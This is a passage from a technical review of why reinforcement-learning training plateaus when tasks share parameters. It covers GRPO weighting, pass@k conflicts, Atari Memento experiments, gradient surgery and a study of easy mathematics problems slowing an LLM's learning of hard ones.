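The new factor is the chance that the group contains at least one success. With eight terms, $g_1\approx0.076$ for the weak task, which is less than half of $g_2$ (about 0.33), so the success rate on task 1 falls after all. The algorithm that Tajwar and colleagues recommend in practice does slightly worse. It subtracts a baseline and skips groups without a success, which removes one term of the series, so eight rollouts give seven terms and the two values become 0.067 and 0.32. In this example, it takes 45 rollouts per problem to keep a task with a 1% success rate from falling, and more than 400 for a task with a 0.1% success rate.

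GRPO also loses most of its benefit on hard tasks when groups are small. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* that the absolute advantages in a group of $G$ rollouts add up to $2G\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, where $\hat p$ is the fraction of that group that succeeded. For groups of eight, the total peaks at 8 when half succeed, and a single success still produces 5.3. A rare success therefore gets plenty of weight when it occurs. But on a task with a 1% success rate, most groups have no success and their total is zero, and the average over all groups determines the direction of training.

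The next table gives $g_1/g_2$, the pull of the 1% task relative to that of the 30% task. Task 1 falls whenever this ratio is below 0.5.

| Objective | Unlimited rollouts | Eight rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| GRPO | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| MaxRL, practical version | 1.41 | 0.10 |

With eight rollouts, GRPO weights these two tasks in almost the same way as average-reward training does. MaxRL doubles the hard task's relative weight, but that is still far too little to keep performance on it from falling.

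No formula that sets the weight on successful rollouts only from how many of the $N$ rollouts succeeded avoids this entirely. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) proved that under any such formula, the average weight on the problem is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $N-1$. A polynomial is finite at $p=0$, unlike $1/p$, so multiplying it by $p(1-p)$ gives $g(0)=0$, which is the condition for a saddle point.

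A trainer can still give very large weights to groups with few successes, and some objectives in Zheng's family weight hard problems even more heavily than log-likelihood does. But the variance of the update grows with the square of the weight. A group with one success also provides only one example of what a success looks like, so the largest weights fall on the noisiest directions.

The extreme case is to learn only from groups with exactly one success. With eight rollouts, this amounts to training on pass@8, and no other non-negative weighting by success count favours the weak task more strongly. The ratio in the example becomes 0.53, which is just enough to keep a task's success rate from falling if it starts at 1%, but not if it starts at 0.9%.

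### Why training for pass@k can lower pass@1

Favouring hard problems doesn't remove the conflict between tasks, and may instead hurt performance on easy ones. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) analyses a previously puzzling case of this, in which models trained to maximise pass@k sometimes get worse at pass@1.

On a single problem this can't happen. The gradient of pass@k is

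$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k=k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

which points in the same direction as the gradient of pass@1 and differs only in length. The two objectives can disagree only about how much each problem should count. At $k=8$, a problem at 1% gets a weight of about 7.5 and a problem at 90% gets less than a millionth.

To find out when that matters, Barakat and colleagues define a measure of interference for every pair of problems $x$ and $x'$:

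$$\kappa(x,x')=\langle\nabla p(x),\nabla p(x')\rangle$$

They call this a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. It is the same inner product that distinguishes positive transfer from interference between tasks, applied to single problems. Unlike the cosine, it also depends on the lengths of the gradients. Averaging $\kappa(x,x')$ over all problems $x'$ gives an agreement score $a(x)$, the inner product of the gradient for problem $x$ with the gradient of average pass@1.

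The inner product of the overall pass@k and pass@1 gradients is then the average of $k(1-p)^{k-1}a(x)$ over the problems. This average can be negative if the problems with low solve rates, which get the largest weights, have negative agreement scores. A small step along the pass@k gradient then raises pass@k but lowers pass@1. With equal weights, the average would be the squared length of the pass@1 gradient, which can't be negative.

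In the two-task model, a task's agreement score is, apart from a factor of two, the rate at which its solve rate changes under ordinary training. If the score is negative, average-reward training is currently lowering that solve rate. Because inner products are symmetric, training only on a hard task with a negative score would lower the average reward.

When the two-task model is trained on pass@8 with task 1 at 1% success and task 2 at 90%, task 2's weight is so small that the update consists almost entirely of task 1's gradient. Task 1 improves at a rate of 0.0015 and task 2 declines at 0.0066, because a change in the shared bias moves the success rate much more at 90% than at 1%. Total pass@1 falls, but total pass@8 rises, because a small change in task 2's success rate hardly affects its chance of at least one success in eight attempts. In this example, the conflict between pass@1 and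 pass@k begins at $k=3$.

Barakat and colleagues proved that such a threshold in $k$ exists if every strongly conflicting problem is harder than all the others, but they note that this condition may not hold. If no agreement scores are negative, there is no conflict at any $k$. In five training runs on a small mathematics model, pass@8 training raised pass@8 by 1.7 percentage points and lowered pass@1 by 2.4, while the cosine between the two gradients fell from about 0.03 to −0.25.

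If reweighting improves results on hard problems, the new weights may therefore have countered interference from the easy problems, or they may only have sped up learning on problems where it was slow. Decugis and colleagues point out that each objective favours problems near the solve rate where $g$ is largest, with or without interference. That rate is 50% for the average reward and $1/(k+1)$ for pass@k, or about 11% for pass@8.

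### Plateaus within a single task

Long plateaus also occur when there is only one task. The three-action example of Mei and Osband, in which a policy takes thousands of steps to leave a second-best action, comes from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020). In that paper, a policy that starts out choosing the best action 5% of the time and the second-best 1% is close to optimal after 100 steps. When these probabilities are swapped, the best action loses probability early in training and takes far longer to recover.

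Mei and Osband explain that such a policy stays stuck on a mediocre action because worse actions lower the average reward. The mediocre action's reward is then above average, so training reinforces it. They proved that ignoring all actions with below-average reward prevents this, at least when every situation has its own parameters. The proof doesn't extend to shared parameters, and they give a counterexample in which their method gets stuck at a suboptimal policy.

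*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs problems with many decision steps where learning can be extremely slow. The number of updates needed can grow as the number of states raised to a power that is itself exponential in how far ahead the policy has to look, even with separate parameters for every state, exact gradients and a reasonable starting policy. These are worst cases, so they show that such delays are possible but not how common they are. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) proves a plateau result for a simpler setting, with a single situation and an objective that, like average reward, is linear in the policy's probabilities.

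Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, carry the argument over to language models and to rewards that are not simply right or wrong. They proved that the length of the expected gradient for a prompt is at most proportional to

$$\big(\text{standard deviation of the reward}\big)^{2/3}$$

If every response to a prompt earns about the same poor reward, the model learns almost nothing from that prompt, even though it has plenty of room to improve. A low solve rate is a special case of this, because the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the solve rate, and this is small when $p$ is near zero. The bound applies to the exact gradient, so more rollouts can estimate a tiny gradient more precisely but can't make it larger.

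Adam, the usual optimiser for these models, rescales small updates, but it does so for the whole batch, so a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes little. Razin and colleagues used Adam throughout and still found the problem. In three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined, many prompts had low average rewards with almost no spread. Reinforcement learning improved the rewards on these prompts only slightly, and supervised training improved them more. Reinforcement learning was still extremely slow in controlled experiments that ruled out poor exploration as the cause.

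In all of these cases, the gradient is weak for reasons unrelated to other tasks. Giving each task its own network would end ray interference, but it wouldn't strengthen these gradients.

### When the range of difficulty has a gap

Another kind of plateau appears when tasks share parameters and all push them in the same direction. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* proves this for a small transformer that must apply a sequence of $L$ operations to a starting state. The model can already carry out any single operation. It has to learn which one to look up at each step, and it receives a reward only if the final state is correct.

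Let $\Delta$ be the probability of the right next state minus that of a typical wrong one. Apart from lucky guesses, the solve rate is about $\Delta^L$, and the gradient is proportional to

$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$$

This is again a gradient that vanishes at zero performance, but here the length of the problem sets how early it vanishes. With $\Delta=0.9$, the model would solve 59% of problems with five steps, 21% with fifteen and under 1% with forty-five. (In the full theory $\Delta$ is also lower for longer problems, because there are more operations to confuse.)

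Training on problems of any length improves the same lookup skill, so progress on short problems always helps with long ones. Training can still plateau if the lengths in the training set are far apart. The model then solves almost all the short problems, and $1-\Delta$ becomes tiny, before $\Delta^L$ is large enough on the longer ones to matter, so for a while no problem has much of a gradient. If each length is only a moderate multiple of the one before, the longer problems start to give a useful gradient before the gradient from the shorter ones runs out. The proof shows that this overlap shortens each plateau by a factor that grows as a power of the number of possible states.

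In a small experiment with problems of lengths 5, 15 and 45, progress on each length carried over to the next. With only lengths 5 and 35, the reward on the longer problems stayed near zero throughout the run. On a plot of total reward, that run could easily be mistaken for ray interference, even though the short problems were helping with the longer ones the whole time.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) found a sharper contrast in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* by removing the easy examples. Their model receives two separate chains of $n$ points each and a starting point on one of them, and must name the last point on that chain. It can move along a chain or jump to the other, and only the final answer earns a reward. If a fixed share of the training examples start within a few steps of the end, the model learns to follow the chain in training time proportional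 to $n^2$, and then also works from distant starting points. If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a training time that grows exponentially with $n$.

In the second case, learning stalls because the model's right and wrong attempts look almost the same, so $\nabla_S$ and $\nabla_F$ nearly cancel. After enough random jumps between the chains, the ending gives no information about which steps were good. The model still succeeds often, since there are only two possible answers and wandering between the chains gives the right one about half the time, which puts $p(1-p)$ close to its maximum. The speed of learning therefore depends on more than the coupling function, and even a solve rate near one half doesn't guarantee a useful gradient. This is probably more of a risk with true-or-false and multiple-choice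 questions than with problems that have long numerical answers, which are hard to guess.

Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar pattern in the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained it on systems of arithmetic equations and tested it on systems at difficulty level 15. Accuracy was 52.9% after training only on level 15, 96.2% after training on levels 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on levels 1 to 10, which are all easier than the test.

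In these settings, removing the easy problems slows or stops learning on the hard ones, whereas ray interference predicts a speed-up. Both proofs about difficulty make the slowdown likely by design, because their hard problems are longer versions of the easy ones. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* acknowledges that real hard problems may also require rare skills or come from quite different subjects, and training on easy problems may not help with those.

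## Tests in Atari and multi-task deep learning

A flat learning curve can have many causes, so Schaul and colleagues proposed checks for ray interference in larger systems. If researchers know the separate tasks, they can track whether some stall while others improve, and whether the stalled tasks improve later. They can then train a separate network for each task on the same fixed data. If a task stalls in the shared network but its own network learns it, the data was sufficient and sharing probably caused the stall.

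Researchers often know only the total score and have to look for plateaus in individual runs, because averaging over many runs smooths them out. As a control, they can then try a larger or differently structured network, which should reduce interference. They can also use a fixed data set, or more data from other policies, which should reduce coupling. If the plateaus disappear under these controls, ray interference was the likely cause.

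Neither control is convincing alone. Data from a better policy contain successes the learner would not have produced, so they also supply a missing learning signal. A larger network may learn faster for reasons unrelated to conflict between tasks. Training a separate network for each task on fixed data is a stronger test, although it also gives each task a whole network's capacity.

Schaul and colleagues point out that many deep reinforcement learning systems, including some trained on several tasks at once, learn without plateaus. Positive transfer between tasks may outweigh interference, or the network's structure may keep the tasks apart. In population-based training, where several agents learn in parallel, progress by other agents can hide one agent's stall. Total performance can also rise smoothly even when the tasks don't improve together. The researchers still suspected interference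 in some Atari games, such as *Ms. Pac-Man*, where an agent must learn to eat pellets, avoid ghosts and sometimes eat ghosts.

### A second agent for the rest of the game

Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) tested this suspicion within a year in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*. Unlike the policies described so far, their agents learn a value network that predicts the future reward each action will bring, and they usually take the action with the highest prediction. Training reduces the temporal-difference error, the gap between one prediction and a better-informed one made a step later. The agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, so their training data depend less on their current performance than in on-policy learning.

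In an experiment called Memento, the researchers trained an agent until its score stopped rising, then added a second agent of the same design. This Memento agent began every episode at the position where the first had stalled and trained only on what followed. The two agents had separate parameters, so learning the later part of the game could not worsen play in the earlier part.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of many rooms with rare rewards, the original agent stalled at 6,600 points. Neither longer training nor a network of twice the capacity took it past that score. The Memento agent reached as many as 14,500 points. It also passed 6,600 when its network was randomly initialised, so it did not need the original agent's parameters.

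The researchers repeated the experiment across the whole Atari collection, starting the Memento agent at the point in a recorded game where the score first reached its maximum. With Rainbow, a strong value-based agent of the time, scores improved in 75% of games.

| Change to the Rainbow agent | Median change in score |
|---|---|
| Memento agent, one starting position | +25.0% |
| Memento agent, several starting positions | +11.9% |
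| Original agent, trained twice as long | +3.3% |
| Original agent, double capacity | +7.4% |

The paper's appendix reports no median improvement from doubling the capacity, which would make the contrast larger. The Memento version of DQN, an older and simpler agent, had a median gain of 17%.

### Interference or too little exploration?

Fedus and colleagues argue that exploration was not the obstacle in *Montezuma's Revenge*, because the original agent's replay buffer already contained experience from beyond the plateau. That experience may still have been scarce, since the original agent has to survive the early rooms first, while the Memento agent spends every episode in the new part of the game. Fedus and colleagues note Memento's resemblance to Go-Explore, an algorithm that makes progress in hard games by returning to the edge of explored territory and exploring from there.

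A further control would let the original network start some of its episodes at the plateau too. If it then learned the later rooms and kept its early skills, scarce data would explain the stall, but if it forgot the early rooms while learning the later ones, the explanation would be interference.

The researchers also measured interference more directly. They divided each game into segments by score, trained the network on one segment at a time and checked its prediction errors on the others. They held the prediction targets fixed, so each test was ordinary supervised learning.

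In *Pong*, training on one segment reduced errors in almost all segments. In *Qbert* it usually helped too, except at the start of the game. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors on all the others. *Breakout* also showed strong interference, and training on later segments harmed earlier ones more than training on earlier segments harmed later ones. The Memento agent had made little progress in *Pong* and *Qbert* but had improved in the other two games, which fits the interference explanation. However, the comparison covers only four games, and larger prediction errors do not always mean worse play.

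The Atari explanation also differs from the two-task model, in which progress on a strong task suppresses a weak one. Under this explanation, learning a new part of the game damages skills the agent already has, and the agent then struggles to get back to the new part. This is closer to the tug-of-war that Schaul and colleagues suggested as a reason for lengthening plateaus. The parts of the game are also strongly coupled, since an agent that fails in the first room collects no data from the second. But the Memento experiment removes shared parameters and changes the data at the same time, so it can't measure how much each contributes.

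Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, later found that their measure of interference in value-based learning correlated with unstable performance across a variety of network designs. Algorithms that reduced interference also improved stability and scores in several simple control problems. These results may not carry over directly to policy gradients. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) hypothesizes that value-based training produces weaker interference between situations than policy gradients do. If so, the Atari results would understate the problem for policy gradients.

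### Gradient surgery

If conflicting gradients cause the stall, removing the conflict should end it. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, tried this with a method called PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients). When two tasks' gradients have a negative cosine, PCGrad removes from each the part that points against the other. For task 1, the new direction is

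$$d_1=\nabla J_1-\frac{\langle\nabla J_1,\nabla J_2\rangle}{\|\nabla J_2\|^2}\,\nabla J_2$$

and swapping the indices gives $d_2$. Suppose $\nabla J_1=(4,0)$ and $\nabla J_2=(-1,1)$. Their inner product is −4, so they conflict. Ordinary training follows their sum, $(3,1)$, whose inner products with the two gradients are 12 and −2. Task 1 therefore improves while task 2 gets worse.

PCGrad changes the first gradient to $(2,2)$ and the second to $(0,1)$, so each is at right angles to the other task's original gradient. The new sum is $(2,3)$. Its inner products with the two original gradients are 8 and 1, so both tasks improve. With more than two tasks, PCGrad repeats the projection for each pair in random order, and a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed.

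In the two-task model at solve rates of 10% and 30%, projection would raise the weak task's rate of improvement from −0.0027 to +0.012 but would not remove the coupling.

Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door or pressing a button. All the agents used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains a policy and a value network from a replay buffer. The agent trained with PCGrad learned every task in the 10-task version, MT10, and about 70% of the tasks in the 50-task version, MT50. An ordinary shared policy and one with a separate output layer for each task each learned fewer than half of the tasks in both sets.

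Separate agents for each task eventually matched PCGrad's success rates, but they needed about 2 million more samples on MT10 and 15 million more on MT50. The tasks were therefore learnable, and sharing a network could speed up learning once PCGrad had changed the gradients. This comparison resembles the separate-network test from 2019, except that each agent collected its own data.

Yu and colleagues blame the combination of conflicting gradients, a large difference in their lengths, and high curvature, meaning that gradients change quickly as the parameters move. Under high curvature, a large step can improve the dominant task less than its gradient predicts and harm the other task more. Ray interference also involves the first two conditions but does not need high curvature, since plateaus appear in the two-task model even with infinitely small steps. If PCGrad helps, that is therefore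 evidence that conflicting gradients matter, but not necessarily evidence of ray interference.

### Do plain summed losses work as well?

Two years later, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues reran the Meta-World experiments with better-tuned baselines, and much of PCGrad's advantage in reinforcement learning disappeared (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022). "Unitary scalarization" means adding up the tasks' losses with equal weights. The researchers enlarged the replay buffer, penalised large policy parameters and divided each task's rewards by their standard deviation so that tasks with larger rewards would not dominate.

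With these changes, neither PCGrad nor any other specialised method was significantly better than the plain sum on MT10 or MT50, although PCGrad's average was slightly higher on MT50. One MT50 run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad, which has to compute every task's gradient separately. Kurin and colleagues think that the 2020 baseline did badly because it lacked reward normalisation.

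They also proved that PCGrad is equivalent to reweighting the tasks at every step. In the example above, the corrected update $(2,3)$ equals 1.25 times the first gradient plus 3 times the second. PCGrad increased the relative weight of the task with the shorter gradient, and choosing those weights directly would have produced the same step. The original PCGrad experiments suggest that direction matters, since changing only the length of the overall update worked much worse than the full method. But changing the relative weights of tasks also changes the direction of the summed gradient, so this result doesn't show that explicit projection is necessary.

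The new comparison weakens the case that conflict caused the poor baseline in 2020, because joint training recovered without removing conflict, but it doesn't refute ray interference. Schaul and colleagues had listed normalised task scales and less on-policy data among possible remedies. Reward normalisation can keep one task's gradient from overwhelming another's, and a larger replay buffer keeps experience for longer. The plain sum may have worked well partly because these changes had already weakened both ingredients of ray interference.

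In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion for translation and image tasks. They trained models to translate English into two languages at once, using a range of fixed mixtures of the two tasks. A well-chosen mixture matched or beat PCGrad and the other specialised methods. Small differences in the learning-rate search changed the results six to seven times as much as different random seeds did, so a poorly tuned baseline could easily make a new method look good.

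These experiments used supervised learning, and Xin and colleagues leave reinforcement learning as an open question. Their result is also expected under the 2019 theory, in which conflict without coupling causes no plateaus. The result is therefore better evidence about whether gradient surgery helps than about whether ray interference exists.

Researchers kept proposing new ways to adjust gradients, and *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025) again used MT10 as a test. But a negative cosine between task gradients does not establish that the conflict is harmful. *Proactive Gradient Conflict Mitigation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) reports more conflict in larger vision models than in smaller ones, though the larger models did not necessarily perform worse. Conflict may also be less common in some large systems. *PiKE* (2025) found that task gradients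 in large-scale language-model training were mostly aligned or nearly at right angles.

### Easy tasks that take too much of the data

When several tasks share a network, one often dominates training. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require conflict between tasks. Standard training gives every task the same amount of data, so easy tasks keep getting data they barely need while hard ones get too little.

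The DRATS method estimates how far each task is from a target score and samples the tasks with the largest gaps more often, while keeping a minimum sampling probability for every task. On MT10 and MT50, it improved data efficiency and the score on the worst task compared with other ways of choosing tasks. These gains occurred both with positive transfer between tasks and with no transfer.

Corrado and colleagues designed DRATS to change how much data goes into each task's gradient estimate without changing that gradient's expected direction or length. More data makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't remove conflict between tasks. The improvement therefore suggests that hard tasks are learned slowly partly because they get too little data. It doesn't rule out interference in the same runs, and the researchers regard gradient surgery and DRATS as remedies for different problems.

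Schaul and colleagues warned that a curriculum favouring the tasks with the most recent progress could make ray interference worse, because it gives even more training to the task that already dominates learning. Many curricula start with easy tasks in the hope that the skills will transfer to harder ones. Corrado and colleagues argue that this wastes data when transfer is weak.

### When the policy's choices shape the network

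*Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines a shared representation trained on data that the policy selects, the combination at the centre of the 2019 paper. It begins with an agent that has to represent three features of its surroundings in a network with two dimensions. At least two features must overlap, and the agent makes errors when overlapping features occur together.

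The agent chooses between a safe-looking branch, S, and a better one, E. Features 1 and 2 never occur together after S but sometimes do after E. If the agent always chooses S, the best representation for its data gives features 1 and 2 the same direction. This leaves the return on S at 0 but lowers the return on E to −0.5 in one example, so the agent keeps choosing S. If it switched to E and refitted the same-sized network to the new data, its return would be 0.5.

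This trap is more severe than a ray-interference plateau, because a policy near a saddle point in the two-task model eventually escapes. Shi and colleagues proved that a policy near the trap moves back towards it, even with exact returns and the best possible representation for its current data. The trap also requires limited capacity, whereas the two-task policy has enough parameters to master both tasks.

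In experiments with neural networks, agents that initially preferred different actions developed different patterns of interference and ended with different policies. Giving them access to neglected situations during training reduced interference and raised their returns. This wider data also raised returns when the researchers froze the part of the network that forms the representation. That gain cannot have come from relearning the representation, so the data must also have helped the rest of the agent.

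## Experiments where easy problems hold back hard ones

The main evidence for ray interference in language models comes from Qu and colleagues, who found that a model learned hard mathematics problems less well when easy problems were mixed in than when it trained on the hard ones alone. But adding easy problems probably also reduced practice on the hard ones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of interference.

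### Mixing easy problems into a hard set

The researchers used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model that writes out long chains of reasoning. They took problems from three collections of difficult mathematics questions and kept only those the model failed in all 128 attempts. Each attempt could run to 32,000 tokens, because a lower limit cuts off some correct solutions and makes ordinary problems look hard.

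Even so, the chosen problems were not impossible for the starting model. When the researchers retested it on them, 0.57% of its attempts succeeded.

One run trained on 256 hard problems alone. Another added 256 easy problems, which the starting model solved about 30% of the time, and a third added about 1,000 easy problems. All three used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. The researchers then tested the models on the hard training problems and on two competitions, the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the generally harder 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

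| Training set | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME, pass@1 | HMMT, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |

On the hard set, pass@1 fell with each addition of easy problems. Pass@16 fell with the first 256 but did not fall further with 1,000. The scores for those two mixtures, 23.8% and 25.1%, differ by about three problems out of 256, so they were practically level. With sixteen tries, the model trained on 1,000 easy problems solved about as many hard problems as the one trained on 256, but it solved them much less reliably.

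The model improved on the hard problems with both mixtures, since even 2.2% is about four times the starting rate. In the two-task model, by contrast, conflict can push performance on a weak task below its starting level. Some individual problems may have got worse, but on average the mixtures only made the gains smaller.

The competition scores moved in the opposite direction. As the researchers added easy problems, AIME pass@1 rose from 49.6% to 57.2% and then 61.9%, and HMMT scores rose by about six points. A developer who watched only AIME would have considered the easy problems a success. Qu and colleagues attribute the gains to the overlap in difficulty between the easy set and the benchmarks.

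The hard-set scores are measured on the training problems, so they may partly reflect memorisation. Training on the hard set alone raised pass@1 on that set by 13 points but raised AIME by only 1.5. The experiment therefore shows that easy problems reduced learning on these hard problems, but not that they made the model worse at difficult mathematics in general.

### One hard problem and one easy problem

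To study the effect more closely, the researchers cut the training set to one hard problem and one easy one. They tried this with the easy problem most similar to the hard one and with the least similar, judged by the model's internal representations of the text. The starting model solved both easy problems at similar rates.

When the model practised the hard problem alone, it often earned no reward at first, but it learned quickly once it happened to succeed. When it also practised the unrelated easy problem, it soon mastered that one but learned the hard one much more slowly.

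Qu and colleagues write in the main text that adding the related problem "slightly accelerates training", but in the figure caption they write that this mixture "requires many more training steps to solve the hard problem" than training on the hard problem alone. Both could be true if the related problem sped up early progress but delayed mastery. In both descriptions, the related problem did less harm than the unrelated one.

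That comparison is the study's best evidence for interference. The two easy problems had similar starting solve rates and presumably took the same share of the rollouts, so they should have caused about equal dilution. The difference in results must then come from the content of the problems or from chance.

The comparison still does not establish that the unrelated problem actively interfered with learning the hard one. If both easy problems slowed learning equally by taking up rollouts, and the related one also taught a useful skill, the related mixture would do better even if the unrelated problem's gradients never conflicted with the hard problem's.

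One of the study's plots shows success on the hard problem against the number of rollouts spent on it, so it compares runs after equal practice on that problem. The researchers use the plot to show that their remedy needs fewer rollouts, and they do not discuss dilution. Even at equal numbers of rollouts, the hard-only run could have an advantage because of the optimiser. Adam, for example, takes smaller steps when recent gradients have been large, so frequent gradients from an easy problem would shrink the step that follows a rare success on the hard one.

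Chance could also affect the results, because learning the hard problem starts with a lucky success. If each attempt has the same small chance of success, the unluckiest tenth of runs take more than 20 times as long to reach their first success as the luckiest tenth. Qu and colleagues do not state how many times they repeated each run.

They also plotted the two solve rates against each other, as Schaul and colleagues had done. With the unrelated problem, success on the easy problem rose while success on the hard one stagnated. But two problems that had no effect on each other would produce a similar plot if one started with a much higher solve rate. A solve rate that starts near zero also cannot visibly fall, so the plot could not show the decline that distinguishes interference from slow learning.

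### How much of the loss is dilution?

The published training settings are a batch size of 32, eight rollouts per problem and 1,000 steps. Qu and colleagues do not mention increasing any of these when they added easy problems. If they kept all three fixed and sampled evenly from the whole training set, each hard problem received half as many rollouts in the smaller mixture and about a fifth as many in the larger one.

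The next table compares those shares with the improvement over the starting model. Every number is a percentage of the value for the run on hard problems alone.

| Easy problems added | Rollouts per hard problem | Gain in pass@1 | Gain in pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 256 | 50% | 59% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 13% | 69% |

If improvement were proportional to practice, the gains in pass@1 would be 50% and 20% of the hard-only gain, close to the actual 59% and 13%. This comparison is rough because learning curves are rarely straight lines, but dilution alone could explain most of the drop in pass@1 from 13.6% to 2.2%, the study's most dramatic result.

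Neither explanation fits the pass@16 result well. Four times as many easy problems should have caused more dilution, and probably more interference, yet the score did not fall further. Perhaps the model learned more skills it could use on hard problems because the easy set was larger and more varied.

Dilution also fails to explain the shape of the learning curves. If it were the only effect, the run with 256 easy problems would go through the same stages as the hard-only run at half the speed. Instead, pass@32 on the hard problems rose faster at first in the mixed run, then levelled off while the hard-only run kept improving. Less practice on the hard problems can't speed up early learning, so the easy problems must have taught the model something useful. Lack of practice probably doesn't explain the later plateau either, and interference is a reasonable candidate.

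In another run, the researchers added 256 problems that the model already solved about 60% of the time, instead of 30%. The model learned to solve even fewer of the hard problems. If the added problems only diluted the training, this change would have made no difference, because their number was the same. The easier problems may have interfered more, or the model may just have learned less from them.

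Easy problems could also have diluted the hard ones much more than the rollout counts suggest. The training system filtered samples before each update, but Qu and colleagues do not say whether it discarded groups with no success. If it did, and refilled the batch with other groups, the hard-only run would have filled every batch with useful data on hard problems. At the start of the mixed run, about 94% of groups on easy problems would contain both successes and failures, compared with under 5% on hard problems, so hard problems would make up less than a twentieth of the data in each update.

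The researchers could partly check this with the existing runs by comparing the smaller mixture at step 1,000 with the hard-only run at step 500, when each hard problem has had about the same number of rollouts in both. If the hard-only run is already ahead, the missing rollouts can't be the whole explanation.

Qu and colleagues describe ray interference as a bias towards raising reward where the model already earns some, but that bias by itself is only coupling. They infer the conflict between gradients from the learning curves and do not measure it.

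### Making the model explore more

Because the model rarely solves hard problems, the researchers first tried to make its attempts more varied. They added an entropy bonus, which is an extra reward for spreading probability over more possible next tokens, and a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The share of hard problems solved stayed close to that of ordinary training, while the model's outputs became increasingly random early in the run and never recovered.

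They next loosened GRPO's clipping, which limits how far an update can raise a token's probability. Clipping can hold back learning from a rare success, because such a solution may contain many tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Loosening the limit also made outputs more random, but the model did not solve more problems.

Qu and colleagues explain that one or a few updates can't teach the model a whole unlikely solution. The updates raise the probability of only some of the solution's tokens, often words such as "wait" or "maybe" that introduce a change of direction. The model becomes less likely to take its usual next step without having learned the new solution, and its later attempts become more random.

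The third attempt was to train directly for pass@k, which gives more weight to problems with low solve rates. Larger values of $k$ lowered both the number of solved problems and the average reward. Pass@k training doesn't get a signal from problems that never produce a success either. For problems that are sometimes solved, Qu and colleagues blame how their method shares out the reward, which gives some to a failed attempt if other attempts in its group succeed.

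The size of that effect depends on $k$. In a group of eight attempts with one success, each failed attempt receives 43% as much reward as the successful one at $k=4$. At $k=8$, all eight receive the same reward, so subtracting the group average, as GRPO does, leaves no signal. Other estimators of the pass@8 gradient do provide a signal from groups with exactly one success, so the poor results are weak evidence against pass@k training in general.

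### Starting from part of a solution

The remedy that worked was to show the model the beginning of a correct solution. The researchers call this Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), "privileged" because the model has this information only during training.

For each hard problem, the researchers tested the model with openings of several lengths from a human-written solution. They kept the shortest opening from which the model reached a correct answer at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than about a quarter of the solution. They instructed the model to study the partial solution and continue from where it stopped.

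Training then used each hard problem in two versions, one with the opening (the guided version) and one without. The model learned only from its own continuations, not by reproducing the human text. In the tests, it had to solve each problem from the beginning. The next table gives the test scores without and with guided versions in the training set.

| Training set | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | HMMT, pass@1 |
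|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% → 15.5% | 32.9% → 42.5% | 31.0% → 37.8% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% → 14.3% | 23.8% → 38.9% | 37.2% → 38.1% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% → 14.0% | 25.1% → 36.4% | 37.0% → 40.5% |

With 1,000 easy problems, guidance raised pass@1 on the hard set from 2.2% to 14.0%. It made almost no difference to AIME pass@1, which went from 61.9% to 62.0%.

Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with a hint helps the model solve problems without one because it teaches the model to finish a solution from a promising intermediate point. On the original problem, the model then only has to reach a similar point by itself. Reasoning models often restate earlier steps, check them and backtrack, so their guided attempts also pass through points near the start of the problem that an unguided attempt might reach.

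To test this, the researchers changed the instruction to tell the model to continue the partial solution without repeating or paraphrasing it. The model then did better on the guided versions but worse on the originals. This supports their explanation, because the change made the guided task easier while reducing the overlap between guided and unguided attempts.

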